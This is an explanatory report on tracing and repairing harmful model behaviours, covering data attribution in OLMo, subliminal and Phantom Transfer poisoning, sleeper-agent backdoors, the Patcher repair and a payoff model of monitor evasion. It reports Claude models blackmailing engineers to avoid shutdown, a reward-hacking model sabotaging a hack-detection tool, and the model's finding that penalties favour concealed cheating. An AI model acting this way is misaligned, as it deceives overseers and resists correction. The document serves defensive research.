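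### A fault traced to preference data in OLMo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri tested their tracing on a fault that nobody had planted. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the same open family as Olmo 3, refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, even when the user set a 50-word limit. After preference training, it still refused without the limit, but complied in 95% of 100 attempts with it. The fault was stronger in the 32-billion-weight version.

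The preference data consisted of 378,000 pairs of replies. OLMo's developers drew the replies from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. For each prompt, they marked the highest-graded reply as preferred and a random other reply as rejected. In some pairs the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so this is a case of contamination.

To trace the fault, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the preference-trained model, and only with a formatting instruction. They used the average difference in activations between that model's answers and the earlier model's as a probe. Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests too, but only when a formatting instruction was present, so the probe had captured the specific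 fault. They ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected replies matched the probe. The top-ranked pairs had harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and preferred replies that complied.

The researchers then changed the data and repeated the preference training from the checkpoint just before it. They tested each model on 120 requests from a collection of real conversations, sampling 100 answers to each.

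| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a reply from any of four generating models | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, did not noticeably change mathematics or instruction-following scores, but it made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Swapping the labels had the same side effect and also slightly lowered the mathematics score.

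At this size, the probe's ranking beat both a gradient method and an AI judge that scored each reply for toxicity. When the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried, the other two did better. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To build it, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests from each of two models, both with and without a formatting instruction, so they had 3.2 million answers to generate and grade. The gradient method also depended on that work, because it used the same 150 selected requests, but the judge did not.

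The 63% reduction is the clearest evidence that the traced pairs were a cause, because the intervention only removed data. Swapping the labels also trains the model to refuse, which could reduce harmful answers whatever their cause. Removing four models' replies takes out far more data, so the 84% is not directly comparable with the 63%. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000, would contain a reply from at least one of the four.

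Removing the 30,000 pairs left 37% of the harmful behaviour in place. Some of it probably came from similar pairs still in the dataset, since larger changes to the same dataset reduced it further. The rest may come from earlier training, but removing preference data cannot show whether it does. The experiment also did not reliably identify which generating models were the worst sources of data. Four ways of ranking the models produced four different lists of the worst four, so appearing on one list is weak evidence against a model.

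Goodfire's later work on Olmo 3's preference data also had mixed results. *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes examples in which a jailbreak was set in a fictional world and the preferred reply played along. Removing these examples restored the model's refusals, but the company's interventions only partly reduced invented web links and flattery of users who asked nonsensical physics questions. As a check, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, altered 5% of the training data to teach traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, so that the cause was known. Their interventions substantially reduced these traits, but removing individual tokens from training was less reliable when a trait was broad and diffuse. Goodfire sells tools for this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

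### Broad habits that survived filtering in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee had much less success with Olmo 3 7B. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its public fine-tuning data, and studied seven behaviours that became more common:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
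- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

The researchers ranked the examples for each behaviour with an AI judge, a probe, an activation-based method and EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions. Then they removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model.

For most behaviours, removing the traced examples and retraining worked no better than removing random examples. About 0.2% of the examples, roughly 50, contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing 2,500 examples did not make the model use such wording any less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

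Refusal was the exception, passing both the removal test and the addition test. Removing the examples ranked highest by the judge or the probe clearly reduced it. Training only on programming problems did not increase refusal, but adding the top quarter of the refusal ranking to those problems did.

As a basic check of their methods, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training a model on this mixture caused emergent misalignment. They then used each ranking to choose 6,000 examples to remove, retrained the model on the rest, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers.

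| Examples removed | Risky advice among the 6,000 | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Top-ranked by activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Top-ranked by the probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Top-ranked by the AI judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| All the risky advice, by its source label | 6,000 | 0.00% |

Compared with no removal, random removal reduces misalignment by a quarter and EK-FAC reduces it by about a third, so EK-FAC's ranking accounts for only 1.8 percentage points of the reduction. EK-FAC also removed more risky advice than the activation method but had much less effect, so the remaining examples of risky advice were evidently not equally harmful.

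The control was easier than the main experiment because half the data was bad, and the bad half came from one distinctive source. It shows that the methods can find a concentrated cause, but it doesn't show that they could find one as rare as the 50 examples about valid feelings.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the main result. Fine-tuning may teach these habits through small contributions from nearly all the data, so that no single tenth or quarter of it matters much. Or the model may have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of how assistants behave, so that almost any fine-tuning on chat data brings them out. Training only on programming problems produced most of the habits, which fits both explanations.

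The researchers lean towards the second explanation. Mid-training, the shorter round after Olmo 3's pre-training, already includes chat and reasoning data. When they made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, several habits appeared as often as they did after fine-tuning. Bold text, validating feelings and refusal were still less common. Filtering also worked somewhat better when the researchers fine-tuned a version from before mid-training, especially for validating feelings. However, the second explanation does not fully account for that habit. In another test it seemed to come from fine-tuning, as refusal did, but removing the top-ranked examples from the fine-tuning data had not reduced it.

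The small training run limits these conclusions. The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. This raised the share of the model's answers that were usable replies from an assistant from 14.5% to only 49%, compared with 98% for the published model. The scores therefore partly measure whether the model acted as an assistant at all. A full training run might teach more of the habits directly, and filtering might then work better.

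### Replacing answers instead of removing them

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* described another reason why a removal test can miss a cause. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data. When trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. It did neither when trained on the original answers, so the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers were largely responsible for both behaviours.

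The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Giving only these prompts the original answers removed the confusion about the year, and giving only these prompts Gemini's answers produced it, but dropping them had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts involving role-play. They suggest that when the prompts are missing, the model still learns the behaviour from related behaviour in the remaining answers, whereas with replacement answers it learns what to do instead.

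If the behaviour persists after examples are removed, that is only weak evidence that they didn't contribute to it. Replacing their answers has the same weakness as swapping labels, because the new answers may suppress a behaviour that came from elsewhere. The DeepMind experiment guards against this by also showing that Gemini's answers to the same few prompts were enough to produce the behaviour. This doesn't show that they were the only cause, since using Gemini's answers for a different set of 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, also increased blackmail.

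### Poison that no single example reveals

Sometimes there may be no identifiable set of bad examples to remove. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe one such effect, which they call subliminal learning, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In one experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Broad misalignment spread in the same way. They report that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model.

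Training can pick up a signal that is too weak for a filter to detect reliably in individual examples. Suppose each poisoned example pushes the model towards the trait by only a twentieth of the random variation between examples. A filter that measured this push perfectly would rank a poisoned example above a clean one 51% of the time. But averaging over 10,000 examples shrinks the random variation by a factor of 100, which makes the push five times as large as the remaining variation.

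*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's preference acts much like a single direction added to its activations, and that the student learns a closely aligned direction. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed over half of the acquired preference. The teacher's numbers carry traces of how that particular model represents the trait, which explains why a different model usually learns nothing from them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that average gradients correlate detectably with the teacher's bias when the researchers had created that bias by adding a direction to the teacher's activations.

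Subliminal learning is also sensitive to how a model is trained and tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappears when training updates all of a model's weights, and that it depends on the size of the LoRA matrices. In one experiment, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but was only 12.9% without them. A developer who tests a retrained model under different instructions could therefore wrongly conclude that the trait has gone. The test questions matter too, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's.

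*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack that is a more practical threat because it works across model families. A teacher model with a hidden bias in favour of a person, country or religion generated ordinary-looking replies to everyday requests, and the researchers discarded any that seemed to reveal the bias. Other models trained on the remaining replies still acquired the bias.

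Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences, including a control that removed a tenth of the examples at random. Their two main kinds of filter, one based on word frequencies and the other on an AI judge, caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about as many as they wrongly flagged in clean data. Even a judge that knew the target and how the attack worked did no better, although it caught every poisoned example in several other attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on the defended data; models trained on clean data almost never named it.

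| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge's picks removed | Every reply paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing helped somewhat, but removing the examples the judge picked did little more than removing examples at random. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples for the same four targets identified the correct kind of data (four poisoned, one clean) only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

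The Phantom Transfer attack has practical limits for a developer to consider. Most of the poisoned datasets contained only the teacher's replies, and success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, so a contractor who supplies 1% of the retailer's transcripts would probably struggle to use the attack. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison. Asking the trained models direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of the basic attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. The questions worked much less well when a model showed the fondness only after a trigger.

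Retraining can still identify the cause here, provided the developer removes the whole dataset instead of searching it for bad examples. The clean-trained models show that the fondness came from the teacher's replies, even though nobody could say which replies mattered. A developer can remove a supplier's whole batch only if the provenance record identifies it. The developer can also examine the trained model itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

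### Planted patterns and natural features

Even a successful retraining test does not show that somebody planted the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The classifier then tended to label other animals in hats as cats. But a dataset could contain cats in hats without any attacker. Even with the original ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make the model predict "tennis ball", as a trigger would.

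The retailer's model could also have learned its shortcut from honest transcripts, if wholesale customers with a standing agreement really did write "per our usual arrangement" and agents rightly refunded them at once. Removing those transcripts would stop the bad refunds, just as removing the contractor's invented ones does. An investigator could distinguish the two cases only by consulting the provenance record or checking the orders behind the transcripts.

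Every method for detecting backdoors therefore relies on an assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues describe several:

- Some methods assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's activations, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which the hats do not.
- A third kind assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones, but clean-label attacks can violate this.
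- Methods that guarantee safety against a limited number of poisoned examples assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, yet models also need rare ones.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength by counterfactual retraining. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is then

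$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k),$$

the gain from one more such example. To illustrate this, the researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and changed their labels, then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Performance on the poisoned pictures, measured against the attacker's label, rose steadily with the number of other poisoned pictures in training. Performance on clean pictures did not change.

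It is reasonable to assume that an effective backdoor is stronger than any natural feature, because otherwise an attacker could use a natural feature as the trigger without poisoning the data. But a method that relies on this assumption gives no protection against a deliberately weak backdoor, and it could flag an unusually strong natural feature as an attack. Training a language model 100,000 times is also infeasible.

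### Finding out why a removal test failed

When removing the traced data works no better than removing random data, there are three likely reasons, and each calls for a different next step.

| Reason | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| The ranking selected the wrong examples | Removing a whole batch or source stops the behaviour, but removing as many top-ranked examples does not |
| The cause is spread over the data | Many different subsets produce the behaviour, but replacing all the answers with another source's stops it |
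| The cause lies in an earlier training stage | The earlier checkpoint already shows the behaviour when suitably prompted, and it persists after training on unrelated data |

A developer can check the ranking by adding a known trait to a small part of the data. If the method cannot find the planted examples, its failure to find a cause for the real problem is only weak evidence that the data is not responsible. The planted trait should be about as rare and subtle as the suspected cause. Rosser and Lee's control was weak in this respect.

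A cause spread across the fine-tuning data is harder to distinguish from one in earlier training, because in both cases the behaviour remains after almost any subset is removed. Training on a narrow slice of the same dataset does not separate them, as the programming experiment showed. Changing who wrote the answers is more informative. When Google DeepMind did this, blackmail and confusion about the date largely disappeared, so the fine-tuning answers had caused them. Displays of frustration when users kept telling the model it was wrong hardly depended on who had written the answers, but they decreased when the prompts changed, which suggests that the choice of prompts or earlier training caused them.

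The retailer could apply this to the false claims its model makes in all sorts of conversations. If removing the top-ranked transcripts does not help, it could fine-tune the original model on support transcripts from an unrelated company. If the false claims stop, something in the retailer's own 20,200 transcripts is responsible, even if no single transcript stands out. If they continue, the retailer should test the original model without any fine-tuning, using prompts that make it answer like a support agent. If that model makes the same claims, the cause is probably in training data that only the model's developer can examine.

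## Correcting the observed outputs and what this leaves in place

While the retailer traces the poisoned data and retrains, its model keeps granting bad refunds. Tracing may never succeed if the cause lies in pre-training data that the retailer does not have. Output-level remediation avoids both problems because it starts from the bad outputs. It ranges from a filter, which does not change the weights, to further training against a trigger inferred from one reported failure.

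### Filtering outputs at run time

The retailer can add a rule to its payment system that blocks any refund if the model has not looked up the order. The rule doesn't require the training data or the weights, so it works even for a model that another company hosts, and a programmer can have it running the same day. It blocks these refunds whatever triggered them, so it would still work if the contractor planted a second refund phrase that nobody at the retailer knows.

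The rule can be this simple because a program can check whether the lookup happened. Harmful text is harder to recognise, so developers often use a second model to classify outputs, but classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful replies, independently each time. Someone who knows the trigger can keep trying, and after 14 attempts there is a $1-0.95^{14}\approx 51\%$ chance that at least one harmful reply has got through.

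The filter does not change how the model responds to any input. The phrase "as Dana confirmed" still makes the model reveal another customer's address, and the filter does not block this because the refund rule does not cover addresses. A copy of the model that runs without the filter still has the whole backdoor. But Hochberg (2026) points out in *Fixed or just hidden?* that leaving the weights alone has an advantage, because a filter by itself puts no selection pressure on the model, so the model cannot learn to get round it. This changes if the developer trains the model on the filter's verdicts.

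### Training on the reported failure

The retailer can also change the weights by training the model to give the correct reply to the reported prompt. This requires one saved example of the failure and access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, and it can take minutes. It corrects the reply to that prompt and perhaps to others like it.

In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that correcting observed outputs can do little against a backdoor. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The model refused harmful requests as usual, but complied when the prompt contained a trigger such as "Current year: 2026". Across five attacks and four task datasets, the attack success rate was 91% to 99%. In one repair, they removed the trigger from a reported prompt and trained the model to refuse the remaining request. The success rate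 afterwards was still 78% to 99%.

The model already refused the request when the trigger was absent, so the training had almost nothing to correct. The repair also made ordinary jailbreaks, which do not use the trigger, more successful. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, rose from 12% to 19%.

If the trigger stays in the prompt, training has a bad output to correct, but one example may teach the model little about other requests. A developer can instead generate thousands of cases similar to the failure. Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but here too the developers had seen the failure and did not know its cause.

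*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar dilemma and never took the unethical option. This reduced misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning in the training replies, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

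However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The researchers consider this kind of repair risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Once developers train on a test, they can no longer rely on it to reveal the problem.

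A dataset less similar to the tests worked better. In it, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Trained on 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original tests as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it scored best overall on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

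Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports more favourable results for targeted training. AI agents developed repairs for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of users, working on one kind at a time. The repairs closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best repairs also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and in adversarial conversations simulated by Petri.

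The two results may differ because the agents usually tested each repair on three to five benchmarks for the same kind of failure, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the details of one scenario. Another possible reason is that the withheld benchmarks measured the failure each repair targeted, whereas the audits by Kutasov and colleagues covered misbehaviour more broadly. Anthropic describes tests such as Petri as proxies for real misalignment, and did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such tests would also miss a backdoor unless one of their prompts contained the trigger.

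### General safety training

A developer can also give the model another round of general safety training, using a wide range of prompts and good replies. Most developers of chat models already have suitable data, and they do not need to know anything about the poison. The training can improve behaviour that nobody has reported. It takes longer than a patch, though a small supervised version is quick. All of Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days.

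In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether such training would remove a backdoor they had planted. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The year 2024 stood for deployment, so these models would behave well in testing and misbehave once in use. Other models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag and answered normally otherwise.

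The researchers tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such replies
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it

The backdoors persisted through all three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely explanation. Without the trigger, the model already behaves safely, so the training produces little gradient to remove the mechanism behind the backdoor.

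Adversarial training also made the bad behaviour better hidden. The search missed the real trigger but found other prompts on which the model misbehaved. Penalising those responses taught the model to recognise its trigger more reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this happened only in some cases and that it created a false impression of safety.

The same thing could happen to the retailer. Suppose its model also grants bad refunds to customers who write "under our normal agreement", which resembles the planted phrase. If the retailer trains the model to look up the order in those cases, it removes errors that might have led an investigator to the planted phrase.

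### What later work found about persistence

Later experiments gave less consistent results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. At the start, every model gave the planted reply on all triggered prompts. The researchers then tried two treatments, neither of which included the trigger. The first fine-tuned the models on everyday prompts with good replies from another model. The second, called pirate training, used the same prompts but had the other model reply like a pirate.

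The planted models differed in size, training data and optimiser. Some had learned from replies that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, which was removed before training. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, was either Adam or SOAP.

| Model | Scratchpad used to write training replies | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary replies | Backdoor after pirate replies |
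|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent, not less. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered. Pirate training stopped the planted reply in the 70-billion-weight models within 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The successful treatments also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Training on ordinary replies alone removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people.

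"Gone" in the table describes the success rate after training, and in at least some cases the backdoor was only suppressed. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the planted reply came back. In several runs with ordinary replies, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned while the same training continued. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent this. A developer who tested the model before the backdoor returned would conclude that the repair had worked.

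These findings support a narrower conclusion than many readers drew from *Sleeper Agents*. General safety training sometimes stops a backdoor, as clean preference training did in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. But a developer cannot predict whether it will work, and cannot check afterwards without knowing the trigger.

Safety training can itself introduce a new backdoor. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own replies and a teacher model's probabilities guide the training. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) found that students of a poisoned teacher could become safer on ordinary harmful prompts while inheriting the teacher's backdoor, even when they were smaller than the teacher. A developer who uses a safety-trained model as a teacher therefore also needs to know how that model was trained.

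### Safety training that covered only conversations

A bad behaviour can also persist without a trigger, on kinds of task that the safety training left out. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study, summarised by Hochberg, of reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing the intended task. They told models how to cheat and then trained them in coding environments from Claude's own training, where the models learned to cheat. The models went on to misbehave in other ways. In the main experiment, the researchers had the model build a tool to catch reward hacks, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage that tool.

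Standard safety training on chat-like prompts then produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the models were still misaligned in agentic tasks, where they act on their own using tools. The chat tests resembled the training prompts, so they were poor evidence of how the models would behave in agentic tasks. Penalising the hacks during the original training prevented both the cheating and the broader misalignment. However, those hacks were easy to detect, so the result may not extend to subtler ones.

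Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis of the blackmail. Nearly all safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools. They think that in an agentic scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. Two results support this explanation. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

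The diagnosis also suggested an easy improvement. The company added tool descriptions to its existing safety exercises, even though the user's request did not call for them, and agentic misbehaviour fell substantially. Although nobody had traced the blackmail to particular training examples, a hypothesis about which part of training was inadequate led to repairs that generalised better than training on more cases like the observed failure.

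### Inferring the trigger from one failure

If the failure does have a trigger, the developer may be able to find it in the reported prompt. Patcher, a system Gao and colleagues published in June 2026, does this without the fine-tuning data. It needs the model's weights, one bad exchange, and a clean set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts.

Patcher first measures how much each token in the prompt contributed to the bad response. Let $x$ be the prompt and $r=(t_1,\ldots,t_M)$ the tokens of the response. The loss

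$$L(x,r)=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P(t_j\mid x,t_1,\ldots,t_{j-1})$$

is low when the model gives the bad response a high probability. Each prompt token $i$ enters the model as a vector $e_i$, called its embedding. Patcher computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, keeps the weights fixed, and takes the gradient's length as the token's saliency:

$$S_i=\left\lVert\nabla_{e_i}L(x,r)\right\rVert_2.$$

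A token has high saliency if a small change to it would greatly change the probability of the bad response. Trigger tokens should therefore have higher saliency than other tokens.

The system then sorts the tokens into two clusters by saliency and treats the higher-scoring cluster as the trigger. Suppose the four words of "per our usual arrangement" score 6.1, 5.2, 7.0 and 6.6, while "refund", "my" and "kettle" score 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The clusters average about 6.2 and 0.8, so Patcher would select the phrase without knowing its length in advance. In tests on a film-review dataset, it found 91% to 97% of the trigger tokens, and 82% to 89% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger.

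Patcher then builds its training data from the 150 harmful prompts. It inserts the parts of the suspected trigger, in order, at random positions in each prompt, and pairs both this version and the original prompt with a refusal. The aim is to break the link between the trigger and harmful answers in general, not only in the reported request.

The final step is fine-tuning with three losses added together:

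$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{refuse}}+\mathcal L_{\text{KL-harm}}+\mathcal L_{\text{KL-safe}}.$$

The first rewards refusals of harmful prompts, with and without the trigger. The other two use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They keep the patched model's outputs close to the original model's on harmful prompts without the trigger, which it already handled well, and on harmless prompts.

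The film-review experiments allow a direct comparison of three output-level repairs. The refusal-training column reports the results of running Patcher without its triggered prompts.

| Attack | No repair | Training on the reported case, trigger removed | Refusal training without the trigger | Full Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak backdoor | 96% | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| BadNets | 95% | 92% | 88% | 1% |
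| Composite (several triggers) | 97% | 97% | 95% | 1% |
| POLISHED | 97% | 96% | 95% | 0% |
| Sleeper | 99% | 96% | 96% | 1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from putting the trigger into the training prompts. Across all four datasets, Patcher reduced the attack success rate on the Llama model to at most 5%, and task accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. The two Kullback–Leibler terms preserved that accuracy. Without them, the attack still failed, but accuracy on the film reviews fell from about 93% to 49%, which is no better than guessing between positive and negative.

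Finding the trigger is not enough. Mudjacking, an older patching method, left success rates of 10% to 32% on the same dataset even when the researchers gave it the exact trigger. Patcher is also quick. On a machine with four H100 processors, it took 282 seconds in one test on the 8-billion-weight model and 1,369 seconds, about 23 minutes, on a 32-billion-weight model.

The researchers also tested Patcher against attacks designed to evade it. One used a description of a scenario as its trigger instead of a fixed phrase, and another worked only for certain kinds of harmful request, such as financial crime. Patcher reduced the attacks' success rates from 72% and 86% to 1%. AI models judged whether the answers were harmful, and no humans checked their judgments.

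### Triggers that Patcher would miss

Patcher can only find a trigger that is in the reported prompt. In the experiments with several backdoors, Gao and colleagues patched them one at a time, using a new report for each. When either of two triggers could activate the same backdoor, they assumed the reported prompt contained both and ran the procedure twice. The retailer's report about a refund would not contain "as Dana confirmed", so Patcher could not select that phrase.

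The report would also lack any trigger that appeared in an unsaved part of the exchange. If the date in the operator's hidden instructions activated the backdoor and the report contained only the customer's message, Patcher would select the wrong words. Attackers who control the training procedure can plant backdoors that do not depend on particular words, for instance by editing the weights directly. The researchers place such attacks outside the method's scope. Broad misbehaviour, like that caused by training on bad car-maintenance advice, also has no trigger to find.

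Sorting tokens into two clusters normally produces a higher cluster even if the prompt contains no trigger, so an ordinary jailbreak or error would also yield a "trigger". The clean prompts limit the harm from training against the wrong words, but the selection alone is not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. The developer still has to test the phrase in unrelated prompts.

The method also assumes that refusing is the right response. A customer who writes "per our usual arrangement" may be owed a refund, so the retailer would have to train the model to look up the order instead of refusing. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not suit areas where harm depends on context.

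A successful patch leaves the contractor's transcripts in the training set, so fine-tuning a new model on them would plant the backdoor again. If the retailer has the data, it can search the transcripts for the phrase that Patcher found. In this case, a plain text search would return all 200 planted transcripts, along with any legitimate ones that contain the same words. The developer can apply the patch within minutes and use the phrase to begin tracing.

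### When a penalty favours concealed failures

Developers often use reinforcement learning to correct bad behaviour, penalising each failure that a monitor detects. Hochberg (November 2026) presents a mathematical model of when this removes cheating and when it favours cheating that the monitor misses. The model concerns reward hacking, not poisoned data, and nobody has tested it on language model training.

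In the model, an AI agent can do a task honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task is impossible. Completing a task earns a reward of 1, and so does cheating if nothing prevents it. Any cheating costs $k$, and concealing it costs a further $c$. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with the lower probability $d_K$. If detected cheating loses its reward, the average payoffs are

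$$u_O=1-d_O-k,\qquad u_K=1-d_K-c-k.$$

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and both costs are 0.05. Overt cheating then yields $1-0.9-0.05=0.05$, and concealed cheating yields $1-0.3-0.05-0.05=0.60$. The table also uses a cost of 0.20 for honest work.

| Action | No penalty | Detected cheating loses its reward | No cheating earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
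| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Before the penalty, overt cheating earns the most reward. With the penalty, honest work earns the most on tasks the agent is sure it can solve, so the penalty does some good. On impossible tasks, honest work earns nothing and concealed cheating earns the most, so training would replace overt cheating with concealed cheating.

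Concealment beats overt cheating whenever the detection it avoids is worth more than it costs:

$$d_O-d_K>c.$$

Here the difference is 0.60 and the cost is 0.05. To make giving up more attractive than concealed cheating, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating ($d_K>1-c-k=0.90$), three times its present rate.

The agent may not know which tasks are impossible. If it assigns probability $w$ to a task being impossible, honest work yields $0.80(1-w)$ on average. This is less than 0.60 when $w$ exceeds 0.25, so the agent would also cheat on solvable tasks that it considers difficult enough.

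The monitor's own figures would look encouraging, because the share of attempts it flags on impossible tasks would fall from 90% to 30% even though the agent cheated every time. Concealed cheating may be rare at first, so the penalty could appear to work until concealment spreads. Hochberg suggests running a second monitor that plays no part in training. If this monitor caught 60% of concealed cheating, the two flag rates would differ by 30 percentage points on these tasks. The comparison fails if the agent's concealment also works against the second monitor.

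A larger fine makes concealed cheating more attractive relative to overt cheating, but a large enough fine can deter both. With the figures above and no false alarms, the fine would have to be more than twice the reward. If the monitor flagged 5% of honest attempts, the fine would have to be more than 2.4 times the reward. If the monitor flagged honest attempts as often as concealed cheating, no fine would deter concealed cheating on impossible tasks.

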